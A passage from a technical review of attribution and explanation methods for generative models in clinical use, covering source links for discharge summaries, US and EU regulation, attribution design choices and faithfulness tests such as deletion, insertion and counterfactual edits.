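| Without Wednesday's pharmacist note | 0.89 |
| Without Monday's admission list | 0.20 |

The link to the pharmacist's note is a good citation because the note supports the sentence. It would be a poor explanation of how the model produced the sentence, since the model relied almost entirely on the admission list.

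The clinician who signs this summary only needs the dose to be right, and a pharmacist's check is probably better evidence of that than an admission list. The deletion results matter more to whoever maintains the system, because they suggest what could go wrong with another patient. If the pharmacist lowers that patient's dose to 3 mg on Wednesday, the model may still copy 5 mg from Monday's admission list.

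The source link might not reveal that error. A program that looks for the passage most similar to the sentence would link to Monday's list, which contains the 5 mg dose, and a reviewer who opened only that link would see a match. A safer program would also search for passages that contradict the sentence, especially later ones. This would catch the wrong dose even if no one knew which passage the model had used.

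### Which errors source links catch

The first three errors in this table come from the GPT-4 summaries studied by Williams et al. and Kahl et al., and the others are invented. The last two columns are judgments about what a source link would probably do, not trial results.

| Error in the draft | What the reviewer finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Moderate" aortic stenosis when the note has "severe" | The cardiology note, with a different word | Caught if the reviewer reads the passage closely |
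| Specialist follow-up that was not in the note | No source, or a loosely related one | Caught if the system leaves the sentence unlinked |
| The sign-out plan given as the final plan | An entry with the same plan | Missed unless the reviewer notices the time or a later entry |
| An allergy that an earlier hospital recorded by mistake | An entry with the same allergy | Missed |
| "Improved after antibiotics", when draining an abscess is what helped | One entry for the antibiotics and one for the improvement | Often missed |
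| A diagnosis missing from the summary | No sentence to click on | Missed |

Source links should be most useful for catching invented statements, because a sentence with no source stands out. But a similarity program can always find a nearest passage, so someone has to decide how close a match must be. A threshold that is too loose gives invented statements a link, and one that is too strict leaves true statements without one. If a draft has 40 statements, one of them invented, and the program fails to link 10% of the true ones, the reviewer sees about four false warnings for each real one and may start to ignore them.

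If a patient's record is wrong, linking to it can make the error look well documented. Only a source outside the record, such as the patient, can correct a mistaken allergy entry.

Omissions are probably the biggest gap, since physicians in the Stanford pilot noted them more often than inaccuracies or hallucinations. A system could look for omissions by tracing from the record to the draft, listing the diagnoses, new drugs and abnormal results in the record and showing where each appears in the draft. Someone would still have to decide which entries belong on the list, since a good summary leaves out most of the record.

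A radiology report that a vision-language model drafts from a scan is harder to trace. A useful link would have to point to the region of the scan where the model reports a finding, and the radiologist would still have to judge whether the finding is there.

Checking also takes time. If a summary has 20 linked statements and each takes 15 seconds to check, a full review takes five minutes. That may use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save, so many clinicians will probably check only the statements that look doubtful or important.

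### A good average and a single wrong output

A common objection to relying on validation is that an average does not show which outputs are wrong. Suppose tests find that 98% of a model's statements are correct. If a summary has 20 statements and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

About one summary in three would therefore contain an error. The 98% figure is the same for every statement, so the clinician can't use it to find the wrong one.

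A model with high average accuracy can also give mostly false alarms. The other dialysis service that Liu and colleagues describe uses a predictive model to warn that a patient's blood pressure may drop too low within the next hour. In the test data, the model caught about 86% of these drops (sensitivity 0.858) and gave no warning in about 86% of the other cases (specificity 0.858). If it made 1,000 predictions and a drop followed 100 of them, it would give about 86 correct warnings and 128 false ones, so 60% of its warnings would be false. If a drop followed only 20 of the 1,000 predictions, 89% of its warnings would be false, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Liu and colleagues say that a model that discriminates well can still be unsafe if its threshold does not suit how common the condition is, or if staff ignore excessive alerts.

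Reporting validation results for narrower groups can make them more informative about individual cases. A hospital might learn that a model makes most of its errors in statements about medication changes during long admissions, and check those statements first. This is useful, but a group's error rate still doesn't show whether a particular statement is correct.

For statements about what is in the record, source links answer this objection better than attribution scores do. A score helps to find a wrong output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong, and the highlight for the mistaken "moderate" might look no different. Reading the linked cardiology note would reveal the mistake.

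Source links are less useful for predictions. No passage in the record can confirm that a patient's blood pressure will fall in the next hour, or that a simulated future that includes a readmission is realistic. The clinician can check the facts that went into the prediction, but she has to judge the prediction itself from the model's past accuracy and her own expertise. The case for tracing outputs is therefore strongest for drafting and summarizing, where the answer is already in the record.

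### What American and European rules require

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that one of its purposes must be to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails a criterion generally remains a device that the FDA can regulate, but failing does not make it illegal.

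"Basis" could mean the evidence for a recommendation or the computation that produced it. The FDA mostly uses it to mean evidence. It recommends that developers state the software's intended use and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output present relevant facts about the patient to the professional and point out problems such as missing data. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in another way.

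One of the FDA's recommendations comes closer to addressing the computation itself. The FDA thinks professionals will benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows how the patient meets the guideline's criteria for them. If the software works by applying the guideline's rules, this display is also a faithful explanation of how it produced the list. If a language model wrote the list, the display could be accurate about the guideline and the patient even if the model had favoured a drug because its name was common in the training text. The professional could still use the display to check whether the drug was suitable, but she would not learn from it why the model recommended the drug.

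The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, gets worse under time pressure. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA left unclear when a decision counts as time-critical. Covington also says the guidance does not address AI, although the FDA does mention AI techniques as one approach that developers might need to describe.

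Whether a generative model qualifies for the exemption can depend more on its type of input than on its explanation. The FDA lists discharge papers among its examples of patient summaries that can qualify. But software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, so a vision-language model that drafts a report from an X-ray remains a device however good its explanations are.

According to Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, the European Union's AI Act also does not prescribe heat maps, SHAP or any other explanation method. Providers of high-risk systems must instead give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the system's limitations and oversee it effectively. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that explanation methods may help a provider comply.

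Hospitals will have to wait for these duties. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products. The Act's general transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. They include marking AI-generated content, which tells readers that a model wrote a text but doesn't explain why the model produced that text.

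Article 86 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. It covers stand-alone high-risk uses such as emergency triage. The organisation that made the decision must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A hospital could do this by telling a patient that the software had rated her case as less urgent, that a nurse had confirmed the rating, and which symptoms the nurse had considered.

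Neither the American criterion nor these European duties explicitly require a faithful account of the model's computation. A vendor could meet much of what they require with validation results, source links and clear warnings about missing data. But if the vendor also supplies a heat map to help clinicians interpret an output, and the map misrepresents how the model works, it would be hard to argue that the map helps them do so.

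## Which question an attribution score answers

Whether a heat map misrepresents a model depends partly on what the reader thinks it shows. In the example of the two drugs and the bleeding warning, aspirin's Shapley value of 2 and its leave-one-out score of 4 were both correct, but a clinician who wants to know how far the warning score falls without aspirin needs the leave-one-out score.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey attribution methods for predictive models and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions. The scores depend on choices such as what replaces a missing feature, which baseline the method uses and which altered inputs count as nearby. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, and calls the question of which of two methods is correct "usually ill-posed". That is fair when nobody has said what the scores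 are for, but once the clinician has said what she wants to know about aspirin, only one of the two methods is correct.

### Five choices and a translated sentence

Generative models need further choices, because they read their own output as they write. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should state five things, which together make up a "contract":

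- the score, such as the log-probability of a word
- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest
- the output to explain, which could be one word or a whole passage
- the generation process, such as writing word by word or denoising in steps
- the eligible features, meaning the parts that can receive credit

In Nguyen's example, a user asks a language model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and it writes "Le chien est noir". Suppose we use Integrated Gradients to explain the output "noir". If both the prompt and the generated prefix can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit and the prefix stays fixed, most of it goes to "black". The model, the translation and the attribution method are the same in both cases.

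Fixed words are still part of the model's input, but they get a score of zero because Integrated Gradients keeps them at their real values along the whole path instead of starting them from an empty baseline. The whole French sentence can also be explained from the prompt by adding up the log-probabilities of its words.

Both maps for "noir" can be right, because the scores on "Le chien est" describe how the model predicted its next word, while the score on "black" shows where the meaning came from. Existing tools differ in the same way. ContextCite scores only passages in the context, whereas Inseq and Captum, two software toolkits, typically score the generated prefix too. Their scores for one sentence of a discharge summary could differ even if all the tools work correctly.

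A test of the scores has to match these choices. Nguyen's rule is to change only the eligible features, leave the fixed ones alone, and measure the change in the same score. To test an explanation of a whole passage, the researcher should therefore recompute the probability of the original passage. Generating a new passage tests something else, which may partly explain why MExGen's rankings based on log-probability agreed only moderately with its rankings based on text similarity.

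### A referral that was not in the note

One of the GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues studied mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, but the note it summarized did not. Suppose a developer reproduces this error with a model whose probabilities are available, and runs an attribution method on the word "neurology". The method gives most of the credit to "rheumatology and", which the model has just written, and very little to the note. The developer concludes that the note had nothing to do with the error.

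Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly show which words helped to predict "neurology", but the developer took them to show whether the note mattered. To find that out, he needs to make only the note eligible and keep the generated words fixed.

In this invented continuation, he deletes one symptom at a time from the note and recomputes the log-probability of the original words.

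| Deleted from the note | Fall for "rheumatology" | Fall for "neurology", with "rheumatology" kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joint pain in both hands" | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| "Tingling in the fingers" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The note did matter, but the table also shows a weakness of keeping the prefix fixed. Joint pain seems to have almost no effect on "neurology", because "rheumatology" is still in the prefix and suggests a second specialist. If the model had written a new summary without the joint pain, it might have mentioned neither specialty. Explaining the whole phrase shows the influence of joint pain. CAGE, a method by Walker and Ewetz, accounts for such indirect influence by also giving credit to earlier generated text.

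The developer's conclusion affects what he tries to fix. If the model tends to add a second specialist whenever it has named one, he might change how it generates text. If the symptoms prompted both referrals, he might instruct it to list only the follow-up that a clinician has ordered. The fallacy would lead him to change how the model generates text when he needed to change its instructions.

### How much the choices change the scores

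Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a generative language model. The model answered 120 questions from the public Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to score every input token, including the answer generated so far. On average, 29% of the credit went to the answer so far, 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt, which holds general instructions. The remaining 36% went to the chat's formatting tokens, especially the start-of-text marker, which attracts credit although it has no content.

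Fixing the prefix also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and on average fewer than three of the top five tokens stayed in the top five.

Changing the score had a similar effect. Nguyen explained the same tokens using the logit, the log-probability and the probability. The rankings for the logit correlated at 0.57 with those for the log-probability and at 0.62 with those for the probability. The rankings for log-probability and probability correlated at only 0.47, which is surprising, since one always rises when the other does. The reason lies in the gradients:

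$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

At any single input, switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every gradient by the same number, the word's probability $p$, so their order stays the same. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and $p$ changes along it. Explaining the probability therefore gives more weight to points where $p$ is higher, which can change the ranking. Leave-one-out rankings for a single word stay the same, because the deletion that lowers its probability most also lowers its log-probability most.

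Some of the reordering may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients works poorly on this model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. As the input moves along the path from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch experts and make the score jump. Suppose the score rises by 5 along the path, 2 gradually and 3 in a jump. Gradients measure the slopes on either side of the jump but miss the jump itself, so the attributions add up to only 2. Completeness requires them to add up to 5, so the error is 60%.

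In a test on 60 questions, Nguyen found a median completeness error of 121% with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. (An error can exceed 100% when a coarse sum overshoots.) When he made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the medians fell to 37% and 17%, so switching between experts evidently caused much of the error. On a linear model, where the right answer is known, the same code was almost exact. With the experts frozen, however, the scores describe a model that uses the same experts for every input on the path, whereas OLMoE switches between them.

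On Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' diffusion language model, the error generally fell with more steps, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps in one version. This is consistent with Nguyen's view that the generation process matters, because the order in which Steerling-8B fills in tokens is already fixed when the attribution runs. But Steerling-8B and OLMoE also differ in size, architecture and training data. The impossibility theorems cover only complete and linear methods, so they don't apply to the incomplete scores on OLMoE, but that does not make those scores more reliable.

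The incomplete scores were still useful for ranking. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the results were better than with random orders for 91% of the explained tokens. When he added tokens back in order, the results were better for 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 and −0.22), so a developer who rejected every incomplete set of scores would discard many useful rankings. However, a random order is a weak baseline, and a ranking could beat it by placing a few obviously important words near the top.

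The experiments show that the choices can matter, but the percentages may not carry over to clinical summaries. The answers had at most 16 tokens, whereas a discharge summary has a much longer prefix and source. All the results use Integrated Gradients, mainly on two models. Nguyen leaves users to decide which contract suits their purpose. He helped develop Steerling-8B, although he says the paper's views are not necessarily Guide Labs'.

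### The same choice in diffusion models

A diffusion language model might start with every position of the answer masked and fill in a few at each step, in any order, so it has no fixed next word to explain. Nguyen sets out three possible explanations using the prompt "The capital of France is", which the model completes with "Paris".

Someone could explain an intermediate state, such as a half-finished answer in which "Paris" has just appeared. The prompt and the earlier states could then both receive credit. Someone else might want to know at which denoising stage the model settled on Paris rather than another capital. To score a stage, the researcher disturbs it, runs the process to the end and measures how the log-probability of the final answer changes. A user who only wants to know which words of the prompt led to "Paris" would explain the final output, and should expect "France" and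 "capital" to receive credit.

These explanations need different tests. Deleting "France" from the prompt can test a score for that word, but not a score for a denoising stage. Nguyen describes all three settings but does not compare their results on a real model.

Diffusion models for images raise the same issue. DAAM sums attention over all the denoising steps, so its heat map for "pacemaker" can't show whether the model placed the device early or late. To find out, a developer would have to look at each step separately or perturb the steps one at a time.

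### The model, the data and the disease

A faithful explanation of a model can still be wrong about the disease. For the pneumonia model, a faithful method would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The hospital's data contained the same pattern, but only because intensive care protected the patients with asthma, not because asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous.

An attribution method can itself determine whether a score describes the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, which require a rule for what the model receives when a feature is missing. Suppose a risk model uses a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and ignores a second kidney test that always rises and falls with it. For one patient, high creatinine raises the prediction by 4.

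The interventional rule fills in a missing value from other patients, ignoring the values that are present. Under this rule, creatinine gets 4 and the second test gets 0. The conditional rule fills in values that fit the ones present, so either test alone reveals the other and raises the prediction by 4. Each test then gets a Shapley value of 2. An engineer deciding which test the model needs should use 4 and 0, because removing the second test would not change the prediction. A researcher looking for signs of kidney trouble may prefer 2 and 2, because both tests contain the information.

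Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favors the interventional rule for a court and the conditional rule for a hospital, but argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. That seems too generous to conditional values, because an engineer who saw the second test's score of 2 could easily think the model used that test. The paper also suggests splitting each score into a direct and an indirect effect, which would help here because the second test's entire score would be indirect. Deleting a sentence from a prompt while keeping the others is interventional, so ContextCite and leave-one-out scores describe the model.

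A surrogate can likewise match a model closely but predict real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network, not a generative model, to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.92 for the network's predictions but only 0.67 for actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so anyone who wanted a simple account of what drives costs would have done better to fit a linear model to the cost data than to the network's predictions.

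That gap is oddly large, because if a network estimates average costs well, the best straight-line fit to its predictions should be close to the best straight-line fit to the actual costs. Part of the gap probably comes from systematic errors in this network or from the way Eshbaugh fitted or tested the surrogate. A second experiment, on Californian house prices, supports the general point. The surrogate's fidelity was about the same among the highest incomes as in the middle of the income range, where the network had been trained. But the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle and better at the top.

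Researchers often read model explanations as facts about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about the data, for example by claiming that a feature with a high SHAP value makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

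Wang and colleagues tested how often such readings would be right by simulating 81 datasets in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained predictive models, not generative ones, on these tables of data and compared the SHAP and LIME results with the true effects. On average, the explanations got the direction and relative importance of the features mostly right. They did much worse on some datasets, and in the worst cases LIME was little better than chance at identifying whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome.

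High accuracy did not rule out these failures. In one dataset, the same feature's SHAP rank varied from first to eleventh out of 20 across models with nearly the same accuracy. Correlated features caused the most trouble, because a model can use one in place of another. Wang and colleagues found that when equally accurate models gave similar SHAP rankings, the rankings were more likely to match the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets, so disagreement between models is a useful warning sign. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

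The danger is greatest for generative models that simulate a patient's future. Suppose deleting a prescription from the patient's history lowers the share of simulated futures with a readmission from 30% to 20%. This is a finding about the simulator, which may have learned to treat the prescription as a sign of illness because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to very sick people. In that case, stopping the drug could make a readmission more likely.

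### When several explanations fit

Even a precise question about a model can have more than one answer that fits all the evidence. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using non-generative networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A hospital might use this rule to flag a patient when warfarin appears on only one of two medication lists.

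A program could compute this flag in several ways. One program could check that at least one list has warfarin and that the two lists do not both have it. Another could check whether the first list has warfarin and the second does not, and then check the reverse. Both programs flag exactly the same patients, so you can't tell from their outputs which one is running.

Méloux and colleagues therefore searched inside the network for circuits, parts that reproduce its output on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that, when altered, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

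When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, the search found 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but want evidence that the problem disappears at that scale.

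These results concern circuits, not attribution scores. For a fixed model, prompt, statement and deletion, a leave-one-out score is a single number that anyone can recompute. Inferring a mechanism from that number introduces ambiguity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to check for this. It treats an explanation $e$ as a surrogate that must answer a set of queries $q$ about the model, such as "what happens if this sentence is missing?" Its average error is

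$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The researcher must state the queries, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. If exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, the problem is identifiable. The paper calls finding that explanation an "objective inference problem", so letting people choose their question does not make every answer equally good.

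Whether the problem is identifiable can depend on the choice of queries. In the two-drug example, the additive model and the model that needs both drugs give the same outputs for the full record and the empty one, but different outputs for a record without aspirin. More varied tests can also help when a record states a fact twice, because deleting both mentions reveals an effect that deleting only one would miss.

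Another remedy is to limit the kinds of explanation allowed. ContextCite does this by using LASSO, which favours explanations with few important sentences. That preference is an assumption users should know about. A vendor could also choose a question to suit the heat map it already has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework can't prevent this. It asks researchers to disclose their choices and, when several explanations fit equally well, to report them all.

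Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation that isn't unique can still be useful if it predicts what a model does and helps to control it. A clinician correcting the wrong plan in the emergency summary doesn't need to know why the model used the sign-out line, but a hospital that wants to redesign its notes does. The hospital could move the line to the top of the note without changing its wording, then recompute the probability of the wrong plan. A large fall would suggest that the line's position mattered, and little change would count against that explanation.

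## Whether the scores track the computation of language models

After a hospital decides what a score should mean, someone still has to check that the score is right. The true causes of an ordinary language model's output aren't known, so researchers change the input according to the scores and measure how the output changes. In most of these tests, they use generative language models, or models built from them, but have them produce a label instead of a document, because label probabilities are easy to compare. The tests are therefore indirect evidence about scores for drafted summaries.

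### Removing and keeping the highest-scoring words

In this invented example, a patient's record has five lines, and a language model assigns a probability of 0.80 to a bleeding warning. An attribution method ranks the warfarin line first and the aspirin line second. The table shows four common tests of this ranking.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Probability of the warning | Result | Better if |
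|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the two drug lines | Falls from 0.80 to 0.20 | 0.60 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the two drug lines | Falls from 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.05 | Lower |
| Deletion | Removes lines one at a time, highest score first | 0.80, 0.45, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.10 | Average 0.31 | Lower |
| Insertion | Adds lines to an empty record in the same order | 0.10, 0.50, 0.75, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 | Average 0.62 | Higher |

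In symbols, if $x_{-k}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scoring parts and $x_{k}$ is those parts alone,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{-k}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{k}).$$

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the selected parts are enough. Researchers usually report the area under the curve for deletion and insertion, which is close to the averages in the table. Similar tests on images cover patches instead of removing lines.

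All four tests use only the order of the scores. If a method doubled every score, its test results would not change, but a clinician who used the doubled scores to predict the effect of removing aspirin would be badly wrong. Good results therefore show that a method finds influential text, not that its scores are accurate.

The tests also create strange text. If an experimenter keeps one word in five, "Patient denies chest pain and is safe for discharge" might become "denies discharge". A language model was trained on few notes like that, so the probability could fall because the wording is garbled, not because information is missing. Madsen and colleagues raised this validity problem about perturbation methods, and it also affects the tests of those methods.

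### Fluent edits instead of deletions

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the altered text is for a model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small generative language model, to label film reviews and news articles. They had fine-tuned one version for these tasks, and the other was a general one trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts.

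For the general version and a set of short film reviews, deleting the highest-scoring tokens made between 20% and 84% of the texts unusual, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder made at least 93% of the texts unusual. The wide range for deletion is a problem for any comparison of methods. Deleting the tokens chosen by KernelSHAP made 81% of the texts unusual, compared with 20% for a simple gradient method, so KernelSHAP could do well in a deletion test just by picking words that are essential to the sentence.

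Judged by the fine-tuned version's own probabilities, hardly any of the altered reviews were unusual. This doesn't establish that deletion is harmless for that version, because fine-tuning for a narrow task makes a model less sensitive to style, and so makes its probabilities a weaker test.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh test attribution methods by replacing the words they score highest instead of deleting them. They trained a second language model, the editor, to restore missing tokens in texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden, given each text's label. To test a method, they hide the 10% of tokens that it scores highest and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the label that the model being explained considered second most likely. If that model keeps its answer, they hide 20%, and so on up to 50%. A method does well if the editor can change the model's answer by replacing few tokens.

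The general version classified the rewritten reviews as unusual at most 11% of the time. The next table gives the average percentage of tokens hidden for the short film reviews, using the smallest of three editors. "Leave-one-out" here means replacing a token's vector with zeros.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 |
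| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.8 |

For the fine-tuned version, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as choosing tokens at random. For the general version, no method consistently beat random choice on news articles. The results may understate how well Integrated Gradients works, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five points along the path, and the method's inventors had found that it needs 20 to 300.

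The effect of rewriting on the ranking of the methods depended on the model. For the fine-tuned version, deletion, placeholders and all three editors produced similar rankings. For the general version, the editors still agreed with one another, but deletion and placeholders gave rankings that correlated poorly. Hospitals use general-purpose models to draft summaries, so a developer who picks an attribution method by its deletion results might pick a different one after testing with fluent edits.

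The agreement among editors is encouraging, but all three were trained on the same task with the same kind of data and could share a bias. An editor can also change the model's answer by rewriting a word that had no influence on the original answer. For example, it could turn "a good film" into "no good film" by rewriting only the first word, which would reward a method that gave "a" a high score. The differences for the general version are small partly because the editor usually failed. Even with the most successful method in the table, it changed the model's answer for only about a third of the reviews, and every failure counts as 50%.

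In a medical record, a fluent edit would replace aspirin with another drug, so the record doesn't suggest that the patient takes nothing. But the score then depends on the replacement. Replacing aspirin with paracetamol may sharply reduce the probability of a bleeding warning, while replacing it with ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding, may leave the probability almost unchanged. Neither result is wrong, but readers need to know which drug was used to interpret the score.

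### Scores that do worse than random words

Another way to deal with garbled text is to compare it with text that is equally garbled. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of tokens that an attribution method scores highest, then compare the result with 50 random selections of the same size. They tested seven generative language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on labelling reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences, rather than on writing documents.

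The comparison uses the share of the original prediction that survives. If $s$ is the model's score for its answer,

$$\text{share retained}=\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for a review that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, and 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, so these two words retain $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the increase over the empty input. If they retain more than 46 of 50 random selections of words do, the win rate is 92%. A useless method should have a win rate of about 50%.

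Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the other 80% of the tokens or replaced them with passages from other examples, leaving out words that would give away the label. With deletion, average attention in Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 86.4% on pairs of sentences, which makes the scores look very accurate. With replacement, the win rate was 42.6%, which makes them look worse than random.

That gap of 44 percentage points is exceptional. Across the 21 combinations of a model and a collection of short texts, the median difference for attention was 1.7 points in favour of deletion, and the second-largest difference was 11 points. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while replacement keeps its length natural. They recommend reporting both figures and placing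 more confidence in them when they agree. This is sensible, although a replacement passage from another review can contain opinions that compete with the words being tested.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of the 56 English results with deletion had win rates below 50%. Of these, 14 came from gradient scores and 4 from attention. In one case, the gradient method picked the word "a" in a review full of praise and did worse than every random selection. But the 18 include win rates just under 50%, such as 49.6%, which could easily be due to chance, and only two of the 56 win rates were below 40%. The results are good evidence that gradient scores often fail to beat random selection on these models, but weaker evidence that they systematically pick the wrong words.

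Some of the models could barely do the tasks. With Basu and Chakraborty's standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled 31% of sentence pairs correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. The win rate of GPT-2's gradient scores on this task also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, rising from 14.7% with one prompt to 68.6% with another. An explanation can still be right or wrong about how a model computes its guesses, but these results may not apply to a model that does the task well.

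For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausible explanations were also more faithful, using sentence pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justify the label. The overlap between the people's highlights and the method's had almost no correlation with the win rate, with every coefficient between −0.04 and 0.04. These results give a clinician no reason to think a highlight is accurate because it looks sensible. However, they come from one collection of sentence pairs, and noise in the win rates would hide a modest correlation.

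ICE tested attention and gradients on seven generative models, but not the methods most likely to be used to explain a discharge summary. It tested LIME and Integrated Gradients only on BERT, in a separate test. The random baseline may also correct for less than it seems to, because methods differ so much in how often their deletions produce unusual text.

### LIME and KernelSHAP on decision models

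LIME and KernelSHAP did much better in Delaunay's (2026) audit, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* However, the audited models are classifiers. Their developers fine-tuned them from Qwen3.5, a family of generative language models, to return probabilities for a fixed list of options in a single pass, without writing text. Delaunay compared their accuracy and speed with those of one generative model, Gemma4-8B, but did not compute LIME or SHAP scores for that model.

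The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, has the fullest results. In one task, it read short synthetic emergency notes and decided whether the patient needed immediate, urgent or non-urgent care. The last column of this table gives the share of the top-ranked words that came from the sentences Delaunay planted as the clinical reason for the right answer.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Words from the planted reasons |
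|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.197 | 0.808 | 55.1% |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.152 | 0.830 | 50.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.122 | 0.840 | 48.3% |
| Random order | 0.056 | 0.561 | 0.502 | 32.5% |

All three methods beat a random order by a wide margin, and LIME and KernelSHAP usually beat leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did best at finding the planted clinical reasons and on the insertion test when the model labelled pairs of sentences. LIME and KernelSHAP's small advantage on comprehensiveness and deletion may arise because they fit their surrogates to inputs with many words missing. The comprehensiveness test uses similar inputs, since it removes up to half the words.

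On the emergency notes, KernelSHAP had a sufficiency score of −0.065, meaning that the model was more confident when it had only the top-ranked words than when it had the whole note. The test counts this as better than zero, even though the selected words did not reproduce the original prediction. The selection left out whatever had lowered the model's confidence, which a clinician might want to know about.

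Delaunay also repeated the tests, replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. On sentence pairs, this raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.195 to 0.297 and lowered KernelSHAP's from 0.658 to 0.584. KernelSHAP's lead over random words fell from 0.46 to 0.29, apparently because the placeholder disturbed the model wherever it appeared.

The most convincing part of the audit tests the methods on causes that Delaunay chose. He added a rule to the question, for example that a routine note should count as "immediate" if it contains the code word "velvet" or "cobalt", and put both words in the note. When a model follows such a rule, we know in advance which words should score highest. The figures here are the average share of the code words that each method ranked at the top, over the cases in which four of the models obeyed the rule.

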